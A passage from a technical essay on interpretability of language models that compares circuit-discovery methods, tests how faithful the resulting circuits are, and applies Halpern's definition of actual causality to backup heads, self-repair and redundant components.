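The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct text y. The second term rewards open gates if λ is positive and closed gates if λ is negative, and its σ⁻¹ is a clipped inverse sigmoid. Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with each sign of λ. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open even when λ is negative, *interfering* if its gate stays closed even when λ is positive, and *irrelevant* if its gate is open when λ is positive and closed when λ is negative.

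Nam and colleagues repeated the fit ten times for each of three kinds of task, in four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For questions about syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but fewer than 2% were in all ten. For mathematics, 74% to 81% were facilitating in at least one fit, and 18% to 38% in all ten. They conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient, so a head's role depends on which others are active.

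We would see the same pattern in the max network. When λ favors closed gates, either A or B can close but not both, so A would be facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in others. Some of the variation between fits may also come from imperfect optimization. Closing a gate shrinks a head's output toward zero, so the method has the same problem with constants as zero ablation.

*Multi-component causal tracing* looks for the set of components that has the largest effect when a researcher replaces all of them together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, give each component i a number m between 0 and 1 and set its output to

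(1 − m) × (its recomputed output) + m × (its output on a contrasting prompt).

This turns a search over sets into one that gradient descent can handle. A penalty that changes during the search pushes each m to 0 or 1 and limits how many end at 1. In GPT-2 medium, on a test of gender bias, the method ran 229 times faster than a greedy search and came close to its result. It was 1.76 times faster than picking the components with the largest individual effects, and it found a better set.

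This objective suits backups, because a joint search can find both A and B in the max network. In the min network, however, adding B does not improve the objective once A is in the set. A set chosen for its joint effect may therefore leave out components that the task needs, so it still has to pass a test that ablates everything else.

### How well the methods hold up

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues scores search methods instead of single circuits. For each method, they build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and compute faithfulness f as the ratio defined above. One score is the area under f, which is larger when the method finds components that help with the task. The other is the area between f and 1, which is smaller when the circuits match the model more closely, including its mistakes. A circuit with an f of 150% improves the first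 score and worsens the second.

EAP-IG was the best method on average. It estimates the effect of every connection from gradients taken at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Its results on the second score ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on difficult science questions, where 0 is best and random circuits get about 0.7.

Measuring each connection's effect exactly sometimes gave much worse results than estimating it. On the indirect object task in a Qwen model, exact patching scored 0.49, while EAP-IG, which estimates the effects, scored 0.02 (lower is better). In GPT-2 small, exact patching also scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that exact patching tests connections one at a time, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are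 ablated together. EAP-IG has the same limitation, so this can't fully explain the gap.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model saw five tokens, a target, ten other tokens and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. They made versions of the task with common and rare tokens and ran ACDC three times on each of five versions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

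The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. This doesn't show that the models copy rare tokens in a special way, because the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the *same* version also gave different circuits. The researchers call the apparent difference *phantom specialization*.

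To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the tests could still have missed a small advantage or a difference between token positions.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines *circuit non-uniqueness* as the existence of two different circuits that are both faithful. It measures their overlap as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits {A} and {B} in the max network have zero overlap.

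The copying study also found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the indirect object circuit, the extra connections lowered the score from nearly 150% to 87%. In both cases, they made the circuit seem to match the full model more closely than it did with the selected connections alone.

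In this study, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that choosing the connections with the highest individual scores can leave pieces that don't form a path. EAP-IG therefore isn't a safe default, even though it won the benchmark. The two results are compatible because the benchmark used other tasks, averaged over many circuit sizes and measured logit differences.

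A still more basic problem is that the more faithful of two circuits may behave worse. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size in pretrained models. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output distribution was to the model's, and behavior by how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts (or, for the greater-than task, a valid year). Under resampling, the more faithful circuit behaved worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

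These percentages overstate the problem. In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit lost by an average of only one or two percentage points, measured on 100 prompts, so some of the reversals may be noise. The behavior score also comes from an ablated network, so it isn't an independent standard. The effect of changing the replacement is harder to dismiss. Among edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, and the preferred circuit in those pairs lost by about 26 points.

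Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. The circuit's components receive replaced inputs, and the circuit that performs best with those inputs may not be the one that best reproduces the model. They took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the clean signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 random sets per case, so this result should be compared with how often the same search would reverse a *correct* ranking.

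Researchers can also test a circuit without ablating anything, by using it to predict the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result doesn't depend on a replacement value.

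### A checklist for circuit claims

- **Test the circuit as described.** If it consists of connections at certain token positions, ablate the other connections and positions. For the indirect object circuit, ablating connections instead of heads changed 87% to nearly 150%.
- **Name the replacement and the prompts it comes from.** The sports circuit scored 0% with resampling because the replacements pointed to another sport.
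- **Show the spread across prompts.** An average of 87% hid single prompts above 10,000%.
- **Compare with a simpler circuit.** Thirteen heads matched GPT-2 small more closely than all 26.
- **Search for subsets that break the match.** Random subsets suggested that the indirect object circuit was complete, but a greedy search found a gap of 3.09.
- **Ablate only part of what lies outside.** The circuit {A} passed every test while B and D cancelled.
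- **Repeat the search, and try each circuit on the other inputs.** Without this, the circuits for rare and common tokens would have looked like two mechanisms.
- **Rank rival circuits with more than one replacement.** Zeros misranked more than half the pairs of greater-than circuits.

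## Naming the cause of a single output when there are backups

Circuit tests average over many prompts, so they describe what a network generally does on a task. Someone investigating a single answer wants to know what produced that answer. Philosophers call the first a question of type causality and the second a question of actual causality. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as a claim about type causality, and the claim that David got cancer because he smoked heavily for 30 years as one about actual causality.

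The two questions can have different answers when a network has backups. A backup head may be able to copy a name, but if it was inactive on a prompt, it did not produce the answer there. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper on the Hydra effect by asking whether responsibility for an output lies with the attention layer that acts in the intact network or with the components that would compensate for its loss. They suggested that the theory of actual causation might help, but did not apply it.

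### Where the usual test fails

The simplest test for a cause comes from the law, where A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Ablating a component with nothing frozen is a test of this kind, and it gives the wrong answer in two well-known situations.

One is *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so her throw fails the but-for test, even though almost everyone would call it a cause.

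The other is *overdetermination*. Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match there, and either alone would have burned it down. By the but-for test, neither was a cause of the fire.

### Halpern's definition

Halpern's 2015 definition repairs the but-for test by allowing some variables to be held at the values they actually had. To decide whether a candidate caused an outcome:

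1. Check that the candidate had the value in question and that the outcome occurred.
2. Look for a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not occur if W kept its actual values and the candidate had a different value. Variables outside W react as usual.
3. If the candidate consists of several variables, check that no smaller part of it passes the second step.

The third step excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

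In a network, the actual values are those of the clean run, so the definition of a cause now includes freezing at clean values. Woodward's test for a direct cause also holds variables fixed, but it fixes all the other variables in the set and can fix them at any values.

In the rock-throwing case, we need a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. His rock didn't hit, so we hold that variable at "no". With it held there, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy, because it would require holding "Suzy's rock hits" at "no", and her rock did hit.

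Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that freezing variables looks ad hoc at first. They describe a cause as a but-for cause given something true, such as that Billy's rock didn't hit. They also note that people already freeze variables to trace an effect along one path, for example to see how an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through salary alone.

### A backup that stays silent

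Suppose a network has a main component A = x and a backup B = x(1 − A), with output Y = max(A, B). When x is 1, A is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. Ablating A turns on B, so Y stays at 1 and A seems not to matter. But if we ablate A while holding B at 0, Y falls to 0, so A is a cause of Y being 1.

B is not a cause of this output, because changing B from 0 to 1 leaves Y at 1 no matter which other parts we freeze at their clean values. In this network, which behaves like McGrath and colleagues' self-repair function, the cause is the component that acted.

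*Conditional Co-Ablation* comes close to this test by ablating the Name Mover Heads with their likely backups frozen, but Halpern's definition needs a yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome is that "Mary" beats "John", the experiment identifies the heads as a cause only on prompts where the logit difference falls to zero or below. If the outcome is that "Mary" leads by at least 2 logits, the heads could also be a cause on prompts where the lead falls below 2 but "Mary" still wins.

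### Two components that are each enough

Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and Y = max(A, B). A alone fails Halpern's test because changing it to 0 leaves Y at 1, since B is 1 whether or not we freeze it. B alone fails for the same reason. Changing both to 0 lowers Y to 0, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each of them *part* of a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition also allowed tests that set other variables to values they did not actually have. We could then set B to 0, which makes Y depend on A, so A counts as a cause by itself. B does too, by the same argument. In ablation terms, the 2015 definition holds B at its clean value, while the original can also hold it at its corrupted value.

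| Network | Y after ablating A alone | Causes of Y = 1, 2015 definition | Causes of Y = 1, original definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent backup | 1 | A | A |
| max(A, B), both 1 | 1 | the pair | A, and also B |
| min(A, B), both 1 | 0 | A, and also B | A, and also B |

Unlike the original definition, the 2015 definition gives different results for max and min. Halpern sees some merit in both definitions, since it is also natural to call the lightning a cause of the fire and not merely part of one.

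On its own, allowing values that never occurred would make Billy a cause too, because the bottle's fate would have depended on his throw if Suzy had not thrown. The earlier definitions prevent this with an extra condition. The outcome must still occur when the candidate has its actual value and the other variables have their altered ones, even if we also reset variables between the candidate and the outcome to their actual values. Billy fails this condition because, with Suzy's throw removed, the bottle stays intact when we reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, "no".

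Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, had to strengthen this condition after a counterexample, but their definition still gave some odd results. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate runs and gets no votes, the definition also counts the two people who voted for the loser as causes of the winner's victory. The 2015 definition avoids this because it doesn't allow a hypothetical world in which some of the 17 voted for the third candidate.

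Halpern and Pearl argued in 2005 that some genuine causes show up only when other components are frozen at values that did not occur. But under the 2015 definition, such causes can still qualify as parts of a cause, as A and B do here. The 2015 definition seems better for a single output, because it freezes components only at their values from the run that produced that output.

### Opposition instead of a backup

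McGrath and colleagues' erasure function also hides the effect of an ablation, but without a backup. To apply Halpern's definition to a similar case, suppose the logit difference is Y = 1 + A + O, where the 1 comes from the rest of the network, A is 2, and O = −A is the opposition. The right name has the higher logit whenever Y is positive.

| | Silent backup | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean value of the reacting component | 0 | −2 |
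| Y in the clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Y with A ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Y with A ablated and the reacting component frozen | 0 | −1 |
| Y with both set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Halpern's definition counts A as a cause of the positive Y in both networks. This is hard to accept for the opposition network, because A only offset opposition that A itself had caused, and the rest of the network would have produced the same output without either. The network has cancelling paths, as in Woodward's example, rather than preemption.

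Halpern discusses a similar case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all three versions of the definition. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable and replies that we should ignore tests that produce a less normal situation than the actual one. This test does so because the assassin adds the poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story.

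This reply doesn't help much with networks. A backup that stays silent after the main component has failed is just as abnormal, so the same rule could also exclude A in the silent-backup network. The last row of the table is more useful. If the answer stays the same when both components are set to 0, the rest of the network was enough to produce it.

Both structures probably occur in real models. An attention layer that takes over after an ablation is like Billy, while a late MLP that responds only by suppressing the answer less is like the assassin. The dose account suggests that much of what researchers call self-repair is of the second kind.

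### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablating components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that promotes country names. If the third neuron's response levels off, ablating just one of the first two has little effect on prompts that contain both kinds of terms. Testing a wider range of prompts would show that the two neurons have different functions.

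Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption and writes that a simple ablation would find the main component but not the backup. This is true only when the backup compensates incompletely. In the silent-backup network, ablating one component at a time finds neither.

Mueller recommends several remedies:

- Ablate components that are active, and also inject high activations into components that are inactive.
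- Once a search has found some components, ablate them and look for others that now affect the output.
- Search over sets of components, greedily if there are too many to try them all.
- Develop methods on toy models with overdetermination and preemption built in.

Injecting a 1 into B when x is 0 raises Y to 1, so the first remedy would detect the silent backup. This shows that B can produce the output, but it did not do so in the clean run. B should therefore be included in a description of how the network performs the task, but not in an explanation of that one output.

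Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter even when there are many candidates, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missed causes would not be a random sample. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes of the same effect usually add up, so ablating any one of them measurably changes the effect.

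Since then, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have found something close to it in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections by both noising and denoising. They assigned those that only denoising found to *OR gates*, which work like max, and those that only noising found to *AND gates*, which work like min. On the indirect object task, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from components with different functions.

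This search would miss a backup that is inactive on the clean input, because restoring its clean value only makes it inactive. The OR gates therefore look more like overdetermination than preemption. However, the classification depends on each search's cut-off. Chen and colleagues note that if one search keeps many more connections than the other, some connections whose effects simply add will be misclassified.

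*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that small differences between inputs can decide which of several redundant connections a greedy search keeps.

### Effects that do not carry along a chain

Mueller's other argument is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker's survival. Halpern's definition gives the same result, because without the boulder the hiker lives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

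The same thing happens in the opposition network. Ablating A changes O, and changing O alone changes Y, but ablating A leaves Y at 1. So a circuit diagram with arrows from A to O and from O to Y doesn't show that Y depends on A.

Halpern showed that dependence does carry along a chain from A through B to C if B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value that B can take. Mueller thinks that single heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions. The residual stream as a whole comes closer to meeting them, since all the information passes through it, but it is hard to interpret.

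Circuit searches that keep only components that affect the output can therefore lose the ones that explain how an intermediate component gets its value. An earlier study of the small model Pythia-70M found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it did not show what activated this feature.

Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the logit difference. This revealed a chain in which the first layer detects particular numbers, the next detects lists of numbers, and the one after that detects increasing lists. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every local link would soon make the graph unreadable, so he recommends more varied data and separate test sets to filter out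 such features.

### Several minimal causes of one answer

Halpern's third step requires a cause to be minimal, but there can be more than one minimal cause. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with two-step questions in three small language models. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, here "Simba".

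This made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. The full group of 12 is therefore not a cause of the answer under Halpern's definition, though some part of it is.

In 17 of the 28 cases, changing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the preferred answer, just as removing either the match or the lightning prevents a fire that needs both. This is closer to the opposite of overdetermination, in which changing one component has no effect unless the others are changed too.

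The replacements removed support for "Scar" and also pushed the model toward "Simba". Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. We would expect the pattern anyway, since a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn.

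### Dependence on the chosen variables

A standing objection to definitions like Halpern's is that the verdict depends on how someone models the situation. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. But if there are separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track", we can hold the first at "no" and undo the flip. The train then takes neither track and doesn't arrive, so the flip becomes a cause.

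The choice between heads and neurons can have the same effect. Suppose the output max(A, B) comes from three neurons: one fires when only A is active, one when only B is, and one when both are. If we include these neurons as variables, we can hold the first two at 0, their clean value. Ablating either A or B then turns off the output, so each is a cause by itself. If we include only the neuron for "only B", A is still a cause by itself, but B is neither a cause nor part of one.

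Halpern (2014) proved in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that, under an earlier version of the definition, adding variables can switch something between cause and non-cause endlessly, even if the relations among the old variables stay the same. If the definition also rules out abnormal situations, adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but under suitable assumptions, adding more can't turn it back.

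Halpern defends this dependence in the case of the fire, where the choice to include variables for the mechanism reflects whether we care how the fire started or only whether it did. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that anyone making a causal claim must justify the model behind it. Even then, judgments may differ about cases with identical structure. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) describes how people judge a professor and an assistant differently, apparently because only the professor broke a norm.

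Attention heads have no norms to break, so the difficulty about norms hardly arises for them. Researchers also know the equations, but they still have to choose which components to treat as variables. They should therefore state the variable set when they claim that something caused an output, as they should when they claim that something is a direct cause.

### The cost of the search

The other standing objection is computational. To test one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a researcher could freeze any subset of the other 143, which gives about 10⁴³ possibilities. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, which is easier than under the earlier definitions but still intractable in general. One run can confirm a cause once someone has found the right variables to freeze and the right value for the candidate, but showing that a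 component is *not* a cause requires ruling out every subset.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) speeds up the exact search by grouping choices of held variables. Its algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output for a whole group and discards the group if the prediction can't change anywhere in it. With a limit of 180 seconds per case, the algorithm handled up to 28 variables, or 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of a candidate cause and a held set. It found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of cases. The variables were yes-or-no features of the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, not components of the network.

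Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search for a held set that reveals an effect with sampling. They draw many held sets at random and average the results to give each candidate a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, this score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. But if only a rare held set reveals the effect, the sample may miss it, and in the worst case finding it takes as long as checking every set.

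When a network may have backups, a sensible first step is to freeze the components whose outputs change most after the ablation. This takes only a few runs and can show that the ablated component was a cause. If the output still doesn't change, freezing a different set of components might reveal an effect.
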